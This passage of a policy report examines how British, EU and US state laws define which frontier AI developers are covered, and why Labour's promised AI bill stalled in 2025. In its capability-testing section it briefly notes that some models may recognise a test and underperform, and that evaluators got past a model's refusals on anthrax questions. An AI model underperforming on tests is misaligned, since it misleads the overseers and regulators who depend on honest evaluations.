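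Suppose the developer then uses this model to train a smaller one with 30 billion parameters, also on 15 trillion tokens. This technique, called distillation, trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large model's ability. By the same formula, training the smaller model takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The small model's total depends on which compute the law counts. Under a recital to the EU Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating all 15 trillion tokens with the large model would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough on its own to put the small model over the EU line. If the large model generated a tenth of them, the small model would stay below that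 line. It would stay below California's line in both cases.

New York's legislators tried to address distillation directly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as any model distilled from one of those using more than $5 million of compute. The distillation rule might still have missed a model like the one in the example. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs just under $4 million. The amended Act has no distillation rule.

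### How a fixed compute line wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. If the halving time were a year, that tenfold drop would take a little over three years. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposal for regulating developers like itself, acknowledges the problem and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold that depends on capability.

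The largest training runs keep growing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature would have to keep raising the compute threshold to regulate only a handful of models, but keep lowering it to catch models as dangerous as today's, so it has to decide the law's purpose before choosing a figure.

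Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. After the initial training on text, a developer has the model attempt problems, such as writing a working program, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This can make the model much more capable, but a rule that counted only the initial run would miss it. California, New York and Illinois therefore count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards the total. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example would reach their threshold if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, possibly long after release. But much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts, many of which fail, and the state laws give no formula for deciding which of these operations are part of training.

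Developers can also improve results without more training by letting a model use more compute when it runs. A model may reason at length before it answers, or try a hundred solutions and keep the best. If the large model in the example writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, it uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it works through a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as much and may solve a problem it couldn't solve before, but its training total stays the same. The compute tests used by the state laws, the EU and Anthropic don't count this extra compute.

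Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model that already exceeds the compute threshold, using very little compute to remove its safeguards or train it for a specialist task. Lawmakers could count the original training run towards that person's total and so treat them as the developer of a frontier model. California's wording avoids this by basing coverage on the compute the person has used or intends to use. That is sensible for a student who adapts a model for coursework, but it also means that the most dangerous version of a model may have no regulated developer.

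Compute is still a good way to decide whose models to examine, provided the people who set the threshold can change it. It is much weaker evidence that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Measured capability

Since the law is about what models can do, testing them would seem more direct. Under a capability threshold, examiners would give a model tasks in an area of risk, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and the duties would apply if it performed above a certain level. They would therefore cover the distilled model if it had inherited the dangerous ability, but not a model that had used enormous amounts of compute and still performed poorly.

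A developer can test a model's capabilities only after training it, so it cannot know for certain beforehand whether the law will apply. Duties that begin after the test also come too late to prevent an accident during training. The government's answer in 2024 was to forecast capability, but a company could reasonably ask why a forecast should impose legal duties on it.

The results also depend on how hard the examiners try. A model that refuses to answer looks harmless until someone gets past its refusals, as AISI's experts did with their automated questions about anthrax. Extra tools, longer running time or further training may bring out abilities that an ordinary test missed. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could submit the model in a weaker configuration, and some models may recognise a test and underperform. Once most models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, it no longer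 separates them, so officials need a harder one and must decide again what score is dangerous.

The main obstacle to a capability threshold in Britain is access, because a regulator would need to test a model to find out whether the model fell within its powers. AISI now gets that access only by agreement, and a foreign government can interfere with it. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A capability threshold would need a separate duty to submit models for testing, and the law would have to use a criterion other than capability to determine who owed that duty.

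Companies have not specified the details either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed US federal law for giving far more detail on overriding state law than on measuring models, defining thresholds or providing assessors.

### Revenue, research spending and users

Lawmakers can also base coverage on the company instead of the model. California applies its heavier duties to a developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold and whose corporate group had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check in company accounts, and a company earning that much can afford a compliance team.

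But revenue is evidence of what a company can afford and has little to do with its model's capabilities. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train one of the most capable models in the world and report almost no revenue. One year's accounts also lag behind the current size of a fast-growing company. Gross revenue includes everything a group sells, so a supermarket chain that trained one very large model would fall into the same tier as OpenAI.

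New York has tried two versions of a company test. Under the original RAISE Act, a "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this with a revenue test, narrowing the group of developers with extra obligations. The new test matches California's, which is easier for companies that operate in both states. The old test was probably better at identifying developers of the most capable models, because they spend heavily on compute before they have such a model, while revenue comes later, if at all.

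Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a rich laboratory with no product, which a revenue test alone would miss. It would still miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. Companies would also argue over what counts as AI research, and over what counts as AI revenue when a chatbot is built into a search engine.

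Lawmakers can make a revenue threshold less abrupt by setting more than one tier. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* summarises a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives that sets a lower tier at $50 million of gross revenue and an upper tier at $500 million. Only developers that have trained a frontier model would fall into either tier.

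The number of users is a better guide to some harms than to others. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm with ten million users than with ten thousand. In Britain, ministers have already based the thresholds for some of the Online Safety Act's extra duties partly on an online service's number of UK users. In the EU, officials can consider the number of business and individual users, among other factors, when they decide whether a model poses systemic risk. But a single user could do great harm by using a model to help build a weapon. A user test would also miss every unreleased model, and most copies of an open-weight model, which people run on their own machines without telling anyone. It would be hard to apply to business customers too, because one of them may build a service on a model for millions of people.

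### Designation by a minister or regulator

Parliament could let a minister or regulator name the companies or models that the rules apply to, instead of relying on a formula. Everyone would then know who was covered, and the official could consider compute, test results, spending and reach together. The official could also include an unusual model that fell just below every numerical threshold.

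The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. Britain has a precedent for this kind of power in competition law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate very large technology companies and then write rules for each of them.

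That precedent also shows that designation can be slow. The authority has to investigate before it designates a company, and normally has nine months to do so, during which a developer might release several models. Parliament could reduce the delay by having the regulator designate companies, so that each designation also covered the company's later models, but a new company could still reach the frontier before it was designated. A minister deciding alone might be quicker, but would be open to lobbying and to the suspicion of sparing a company that had just promised to build a data centre in Britain.

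These tests would work better in sequence than as alternatives. Developers whose training runs passed a fairly low compute threshold could be required to notify a regulator and allow tests. Heavier duties could then depend on the results, with a power to designate models that the threshold had missed. Revenue would be used only to spare small companies the most burdensome paperwork. Notification takes little effort, so it would do little harm if the compute threshold caught some unremarkable models.

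### Five coverage tests compared

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical tests for coverage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

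The New York entry in the table below follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entry follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of SB 315 from before it became law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same compute threshold for the final Act. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill turns the June framework's ideas into legislative text and describes who would be covered in the framework's terms, so the table uses those terms.

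| Law or proposal | Compute line | Other tests | Territorial reach | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can try to rebut | The Commission can designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact | Models on the EU market, wherever the developer is | The Commission can amend the line without a new Act |
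| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual group revenue | No territorial limit in the definitions | A state department recommends changes every year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same revenue tier; exemption for academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A state office can recommend changes in its annual report, from 2028 |
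| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same revenue tier | Large developers that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in Illinois must register | A state agency can recommend changes in its annual report, from 2029 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | Also requires over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | United States | Suggests a capability threshold may be needed later |

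Two invented companies show how much the combination of compute and financial thresholds matters. Company A has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $2 billion a year from AI. Company B has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but earns only $100 million and spends $600 million on research. The EU's presumption applies to both models. The American states regulate only Company B, in their lighter tier. Anthropic's test would cover only Company A, because Company B meets neither of the financial conditions. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that meets neither condition would have no duties, however large its model, even though the proposal's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's.

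How the tests can be changed matters as much as the figures. The state bodies can only recommend changes, so the legislature has to pass any new definition. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A British Act could give ministers a similar power through secondary legislation, and the "dynamic thresholds" of 2024 would be difficult to run without that power.

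### Hard cases

#### Open-weight models

A compute test works the same way for an open-weight model as for any other, and is sometimes easier to apply because publishing the parameters reveals at least the model's size. In California, giving other people a model to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so putting it online for download does too. The EU exempts open models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Financial tests work less well for open models, because a company that gives its models away may earn very little from them.

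The British government left controls on open release undecided in 2024, but noted that testing before release could affect which forms of release were available. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to open-weight release in its proposals of November 2026.

#### Models used only inside the company

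A developer may use its best model internally for months to write code and run experiments before releasing it, or may never release it. California's law covers such models because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, and its duties extend to risks from internal use. Anthropic's test also depends on developing a model. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the compute threshold, but most duties depend on putting the model on the market, and a recital excludes some purely internal uses.

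The February 2024 response mentioned binding measures on the design and development of models as well as their deployment. A British law that covered models in development could apply to internal work at Google DeepMind's London offices, but it would have much less authority over a model that an American company used only in California.

#### Systems built by combining models

A company might build an agent from three models, none of which exceeds a compute threshold, and give it a web browser and a set of passwords. The agent could do things that none of the models could do alone. Every compute test in the table measures each model separately, so none would cover this company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that in New York, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on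 them are not frontier developers.

In 2024, UK ministers counted anyone who adapts or combines models as an AI developer, but reserved the proposed duties for organisations that invest heavily in designing, building and initially training the most capable ones. Extending those duties to everyone who combines models would cover thousands of ordinary software firms. Lawmakers could instead apply a capability test to the finished system, or regulate what it has access to. The clauses that ministers proposed for the cyber security bill in October 2026 deal with systems because they concern "AI agents", but they do not define that term.

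#### Foreign developers with no UK office

Other legislatures already regulate developers based elsewhere. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the three American state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

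A British law could do the same, but enforcing it would be harder because a company with no British staff or bank account can ignore a fine. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms to stop serving a website or internet providers to block it. Similar powers might work against a foreign chatbot, but they would do little about an open-weight model that British businesses had already downloaded. Regulators would have to turn to the businesses running it. If Parliament based the financial threshold on UK revenue alone, a foreign developer could have a large effect in Britain and still fall below it, so worldwide revenue would be the safer measure.

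### What British proposals have settled

The British government has come closest to adopting a test that combines compute and measured capability, though this was a preliminary view. The combination is defensible because each measure makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Ministers had not proposed a test based on revenue, spending or users, and had not said who would set the thresholds or whether anyone could designate a company that fell outside them.

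Labour's manifesto promise also left open which developers would be covered, since "the handful of companies" it referred to could differ under each of these tests. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the government defined an incident.

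## June 2024 to December 2025: Labour's promise of binding regulation and why no bill appeared

Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers in June 2024 and won office three weeks later. By the end of 2025 it had neither published a bill nor held the public consultation that ministers had said would come first. Ministers repeatedly postponed the plan but never announced that they had dropped it.

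### The pledge and the King's Speech

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, along with a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, Computer Weekly reported. Those few developers would have legal duties and could no longer simply choose which promises to make. The duties would not apply to the thousands of businesses that use their models. The EU's AI Act has a far broader scope, as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* points out.

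Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had been a little more specific in February 2024, when he said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing data, according to Bird & Bird. During the election campaign, Labour said it would put the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law without disrupting them, and would make frontier developers release their safety data, as Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* reports.

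This was close to what Conservative ministers had considered that February, but they had set five conditions for legislating. Labour set none, so a voter could reasonably have concluded that it had already decided the existing safeguards were inadequate.

The new government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, was more cautious. Ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. This committed them to working on a law, but not to introducing it in that session. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills in the programme, but none was an AI bill. Many people had expected one, according to Euronews (2024). Bird & Bird found nothing in the background notes about what the law would contain.

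### The bill that Kyle described

Kyle, now technology secretary, explained the plan to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November 2024. According to the committee's transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), he said the legislation would put the voluntary code on a statutory footing, so that companies would have to submit models for testing before release. He said it would also turn the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, into an arm's-length body.

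At a Financial Times conference that month, he said Britain would legislate in 2025, Tech Monitor reported. He also promised technology firms that he would not produce a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everyone adds a favourite cause, according to Computing.

On 3 December 2024 Kyle told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would not change the voluntary code, and would "merely" put it into law (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He was partly speaking to the industry, saying it was "incredibly important to the sector, which might be listening" that he was not disrupting the level of regulation already reached. Hersey (2024) reported this the next day under the headline *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*.

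Kyle's two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Seoul commitments let each company decide how much to use outside testers. If Parliament had made the commitments law unchanged, a developer that did all the testing of a new model itself could still have complied. Compulsory testing by the institute would have been a new duty, and a considerable one for some companies.

Kyle later corrected the transcript to clarify that by "the voluntary code" he meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety "Summits", in the plural, which would include the testing arrangement made at Bletchley Park. That arrangement covers models before release, but it was too loose for Parliament to make it enforceable without adding to it. For example, a company that gave the institute a model the evening before its release would arguably have kept the Bletchley promise.

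Under the Seoul commitments, companies write their own safety frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. Turning the commitments into law would also have given companies good reason to make their frameworks vaguer, because a court could then have penalised them for breaches. A bill could have prevented this by setting a minimum standard for the frameworks, but that would have made the rules stricter than the voluntary ones, and Kyle had ruled that out.

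Kyle also did not say what would happen if a model did badly in a test. When Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether the institute would have "teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe, Kyle replied that the dangers were serious, that the institute had been a success and deserved a statutory footing, and that countries had to work together. He did not mention a power to delay or block a release.

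The plan for the institute was clearer. Kyle wanted to make it an arm's-length body, which carries out public work under its own management while ministers usually set its budget and broad aims. He wanted its long-term objectives set in statute and wanted it to stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics". He said no minister, "including me", should be able to play games with it.

Kyle told MPs that the institute would concentrate on testing before deployment and that existing regulators would deal with AI products afterwards. Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the committee, worried that problems could be missed in the handover, a risk that Kyle's bill would not have addressed. She said this can happen in healthcare, where one regulator approves a medical device and another inspects the hospitals that use it.

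### The consultation that never opened

In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked for the next government to be ready to legislate. On 10 January 2025 ministers went further and agreed that specific AI legislation was necessary, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on their proposals, including how the law would identify the most powerful models.

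Ministers said a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary cooperation with developers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) gives the same account. Strengthening that voluntary role is an odd aim for a law that was supposed to make testing compulsory, and it suggests ministers had not settled how much compulsion they wanted.

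On 13 January, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government listed the consultation for that spring. It said legislation would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect the country from critical risks posed by the next generation of models.

On 29 April Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that the consultation would begin "later this year", RPC reported, but it did not begin in 2025. A parliamentarian wrote in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* that Kyle had promised more than a year earlier to launch it "shortly". The parliamentarian had asked for a date in a written question but received only a general statement about the government's approach.

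The lack of a consultation harmed the debate more than a delay to the bill alone would have. A consultation paper would have had to set out a coverage threshold, or options for one, along with who would enforce the rules and what the penalties would be. Developers could then have estimated the cost, and campaigners could have pointed out gaps. Without that paper, both sides spent 2025 arguing about a bill they had not seen.

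### Washington, Paris and a new name

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. The heads of Meta and Google attended his inauguration, as did Elon Musk, who owns xAI. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments and would almost certainly have faced duties under Kyle's bill. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new administration's approach as "comparatively brakes-off" and asked whether Britain and the EU could lead on AI safety instead.

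On 3 February 2025, British ministers were still promising Parliament "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the institute, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates and statements.

A week later France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

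The official explanation is plausible but incomplete. The declaration said little about the severe risks that Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit, but governments often sign vague declarations, and this one would not have prevented Britain from doing more on security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the same summit that international rules should encourage AI "rather than strangle it", as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* recounts. Whatever ministers intended, their refusal to sign put Britain on the side of the country most openly hostile to regulation. It had no direct effect on the bill, because the declaration did not require anyone to legislate.

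Three days after the summit, on 14 February, Kyle announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on security and not work on freedom of speech. The government also set up a team in the institute to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's focus would change but its work would not.

This was largely true for the most dangerous capabilities. The institute had tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks from the start, and it continued to study loss of control. In American politics, however, "safety" had become associated with bias and the moderation of speech, and the new name made the institute easier to defend in Washington. The announcement also illustrated Kyle's December argument, since a minister had changed the institute's name and stated priorities without asking Parliament.

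Later that month the Guardian reported, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer to align themselves with the Trump administration. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed repeated delays to fear of an American backlash. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) noted that people had expected the bill by the end of 2024, and that it might now appear in the summer "if at all". A government spokesperson responded that ministers remained committed to legislation, were still refining their proposals, and would consult in due course.

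### A wider bill, and the dispute over copyright

In June, the Guardian reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a more comprehensive bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright, a contentious subject in British technology policy, as well as safety. Seven months earlier, he had promised to avoid a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one loaded with extra measures. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* summarised the Guardian's report and said the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might be in May 2026.

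Copyright protects many of the books, songs and pictures in developers' training data. In December 2024 the government began a separate consultation on their use. It preferred to let developers use these works unless the owner opted out, and to introduce a requirement that developers be open about what they used. Many writers, musicians and publishers were furious because they would have had to police the use of their own work. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses, according to Pinsent Masons.

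Parliament was meanwhile considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity and the sharing of public data. Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbencher, repeatedly amended it to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments each time.

On 22 May Kyle conceded that an opt-out would not bring the two sides together as he had hoped. Chris Bryant, another technology minister, quoted the admission to MPs on 3 June but insisted that the data bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

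Ministers had two main objections to the peers' amendments. Bryant argued that a compromise between AI companies and the creative industries would have to settle everything together, and that dealing with one part of it in the data bill would not help (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*). Peers also proposed a clause requiring the government to publish a draft bill on AI and copyright by a fixed date. Ministers replied that they could think of no British bill that had ever contained such a clause, since one session of Parliament cannot bind the next (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*).

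The peers gave way in June. On 6 June, Kyle announced a cross-party working group on AI and copyright, which Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* describes as a response to the dispute. The data bill became law later that month without requiring developers to disclose their training data. It did require ministers to publish reports on copyright and AI, which gave them another reason to wait.

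### A new technology secretary and an American deal

On 5 September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer made Liz Kendall technology secretary and moved Kyle to the business department. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI two days later, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Kyle had described the bill in public more often than anyone else in government, and his successors had not personally promised any particular version of it.

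Two weeks later, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy that was not legally binding. They said they would promote AI policies that were friendly to innovation, and agreed that AISI and its American counterpart would work together on measuring what advanced models can do. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, much of it for data centres.

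The deal did not prevent Britain from regulating frontier developers. But a bill would cover some of the companies investing, and the governments had tied the deal to progress on a wider trade agreement. In December the United States suspended the deal after the trade talks stalled. The reported American complaints were mainly about other matters, such as food standards and Britain's digital services tax. If ministers had held back the AI bill partly to secure good relations with Washington, they had not got a dependable agreement in return.

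### How well the explanations fit

Of the explanations for the delay, a wish to align with Washington fits the dates best. Ministers gave a timetable in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, and by the end of February newspapers were reporting a delay. Nearly all the companies likely to face the new duties were American, and Trump had described European fines on American technology firms as "a form of taxation", according to TechRepublic. However, the direct evidence comes only from anonymous sources who spoke to the Guardian. The trade press and law firms largely repeated its story without independently confirming it, and ministers never accepted the explanation. The bill was also already late when Trump took office, if Lewis Silkin is right that people had expected it in 2024.

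Copyright's role in the delay is much better documented because the dispute took place in Parliament. Ministers openly accepted that copyright law needed a slow and careful process, but this can explain the delay only after they decided to deal with copyright and safety in the same bill. They had promised the frontier consultation for spring 2025, before the press reported the wider plan, and testing whether a model can help with weapons has very little to do with paying writers for their work. A short safety bill could have gone ahead by itself. Peers would probably have tried to attach copyright amendments to it, as they had to the data bill, so ministers may have preferred to have one large dispute rather than two.

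Ministers accepted that growth was their priority. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* observed that no AI bill had appeared in 2025 and that ministers seemed to be concentrating on areas set aside for data centres and on schemes for testing products under relaxed rules. But ministers had not said that growth required them to drop the bill, and in January they had argued that legislation would support growth by giving companies certainty. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative peer who had been AI minister under Sunak, used the same reasoning against them in April, when he said that "uncertainty for everybody affected by AI" was a real challenge. A general wish for growth does not explain why ministers found this argument convincing in January but apparently not in June.

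Parliamentary time was short, but that does not fully explain why no AI bill appeared. Kyle complained to MPs in December 2024 that peers had just tabled 230 amendments to the data bill, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was on the King's Speech list, did not reach the Commons until November 2025. But Kyle had also told the Lords committee that the cyber security bill got onto the list because he had a classified briefing on his first day in office and asked for an additional bill within a couple of days. Ministers can find a place for a bill they consider urgent. The missing consultation would not have taken up any time in the Chamber. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that the King's Speech of 2026 opened a new session with no AI bill either.

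Ministers came closest to accepting the last explanation, that they did not know exactly what to require. They said they were refining their proposals and wanted to consult on which models to cover. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that the bill would be complex to draft and that there was no consensus to build on. Kyle promised both compulsory testing and rules no stricter than the voluntary ones, which also supports this explanation. But governments hold consultations because they have not settled the details, so this uncertainty was a reason to publish the consultation paper early.

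Several of these causes probably worked together. Kyle had little to gain from publishing an unfinished proposal while facing an irritated ally and a rebellion over copyright. The voluntary arrangements were still operating, he had said himself that they worked, and no single event in 2025 forced him to choose between them and a bill.

### Reactions

In early 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, expressed concern about the delay and mentioned Vance's and Musk's comments about AI, according to TechRepublic. Her criticism was awkward for ministers because she had worked with Kyle on technology policy in opposition. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, also criticised the delay. On 17 November 2025 he asked in the Lords when the government's consultation and bill would appear (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*,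 2025).

Campaigners wanted ministers to keep the manifesto promise. In December 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, said that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed its statement. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. The signatories welcomed specialised AI for science and medicine, but said that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and called on the government to deliver binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Signing did not commit them to a particular bill, but it showed that support for regulation extended well beyond one party.

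Industry was divided on copyright more than on testing. Osborne Clarke reported that technology companies responding to the copyright consultation tended to prefer an opt-out or a broader freedom to train on protected works, while the creative industries wanted to keep control of their work. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the government's refusal to sign the Paris declaration because it preserved the chance to work closely with the United States. That response did not concern Kyle's bill, which had no published text for developers to accept or reject.

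Researchers also disagreed about what ministers should do next. The Tony Blair Institute stressed that getting the bill right would be both vital and difficult. Centre Think Tank was less patient. Its *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) described growing frustration as timelines slipped, and presented the peers' attempt to use the data bill as an effort to build an interim framework for AI. That probably overstates what the peers were doing, since the amendment the paper discusses concerned copyright and data collection and would not have covered the most dangerous capabilities. But the paper is fair evidence that the lack of a government bill encouraged people to try to regulate AI through other bills.

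### The government's position at the end of 2025

In the exchange that Lord Holmes began on 17 November, a Labour peer asked whether the government was stress-testing threats from the misuse of AI, and whether the lessons would inform any future legislation. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that AISI existed "to provide the Government with exactly this kind of evidence" and to respond effectively to emerging risks. She said it had tested more than 30 frontier models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

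Thirty models is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, but the total does not show how many tests took place before release, how much access the companies gave, or what they did about the results.

According to Osborne Clarke, Narayan said that existing law already covered AI systems in several ways. That law mostly concerns the use of AI. It was already in force when Labour wrote its manifesto, and when Kyle told MPs that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code. At the end of 2025, AISI still had no statutory basis, and developers could decline to give it a model.

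## The Regulatory Innovation Office and the question of who would regulate

Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers without saying who would enforce them. Ministers set up the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) in October 2024 to help companies get new products approved by existing regulators more quickly, and despite its name it does not regulate anyone itself.

### What RIO was set up to do

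Labour's 2024 manifesto said the Regulatory Innovation Office would bring together existing functions across government and help regulators speed up approvals (Dunton, 2024, *DSIT launches red-tape battling Regulatory Innovation Office*). Peter Kyle launched it on 8 October 2024 inside his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The UK government's launch announcement for the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), *Game-changing tech to reach the public faster*, named four initial technologies: engineering biology, space, AI and digital technology in healthcare, and autonomous technology such as drones. The list included AI that hospitals could buy, for example to help doctors diagnose patients faster, but not frontier models. RIO also took over the Regulatory Horizons Council, a group of experts who advise on new technologies, and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund,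 which has given regulators grants for experiments since 2018.

Lord Willetts, a former Conservative science minister, became the office's first chair in March 2025. Ministers had described the role as one of "trusted advice and challenge" (Parallel Parliament, *Regulatory Innovation Office*, 2024). Before the launch, an MP asked what the office's budget would be, and a minister replied without giving a figure (Parallel Parliament, *Innovation*, 2024).

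In July 2026, Willetts told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that RIO had just over 30 staff, whose costs DSIT covered, and two funds worth about £8 million and £4 million that year. Ministers had promised it another £70 million over the spending review period. AISI, by comparison, has £66 million a year.

He also told the MPs that RIO was "not a super-regulator" and could not give regulators instructions. It can offer them small grants and arrange meetings with start-ups. It can also ask ministers to mention a technology in a "steer letter", which tells a regulator what the government wants it to prioritise. These methods work on regulators that already have legal powers and could use them differently. They give RIO no influence over a frontier developer, which does not need any regulator's approval to train or release a model.

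### What RIO has done

In its first-year report, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) said it had engaged with over 150 businesses and worked with more than 40 regulators. It had awarded about £8.9 million from the Pioneer Fund in October 2025, and £3.6 million to help regulators use AI in their own work.

Its clearest success is probably in food. The Food Standards Agency received £1.6 million for a "sandbox", a trial in which a regulator works closely with companies and may suspend some rules, to test how it should approve products such as meat grown from cells. Willetts told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that approval took five years and that the aim was to halve this (*Regulators and growth*, 2026). He told MPs that by July the number of businesses applying to bring new foods to Britain had nearly doubled since the announcement. That suggests companies believe approval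 will get faster, although halving the time was still a target.

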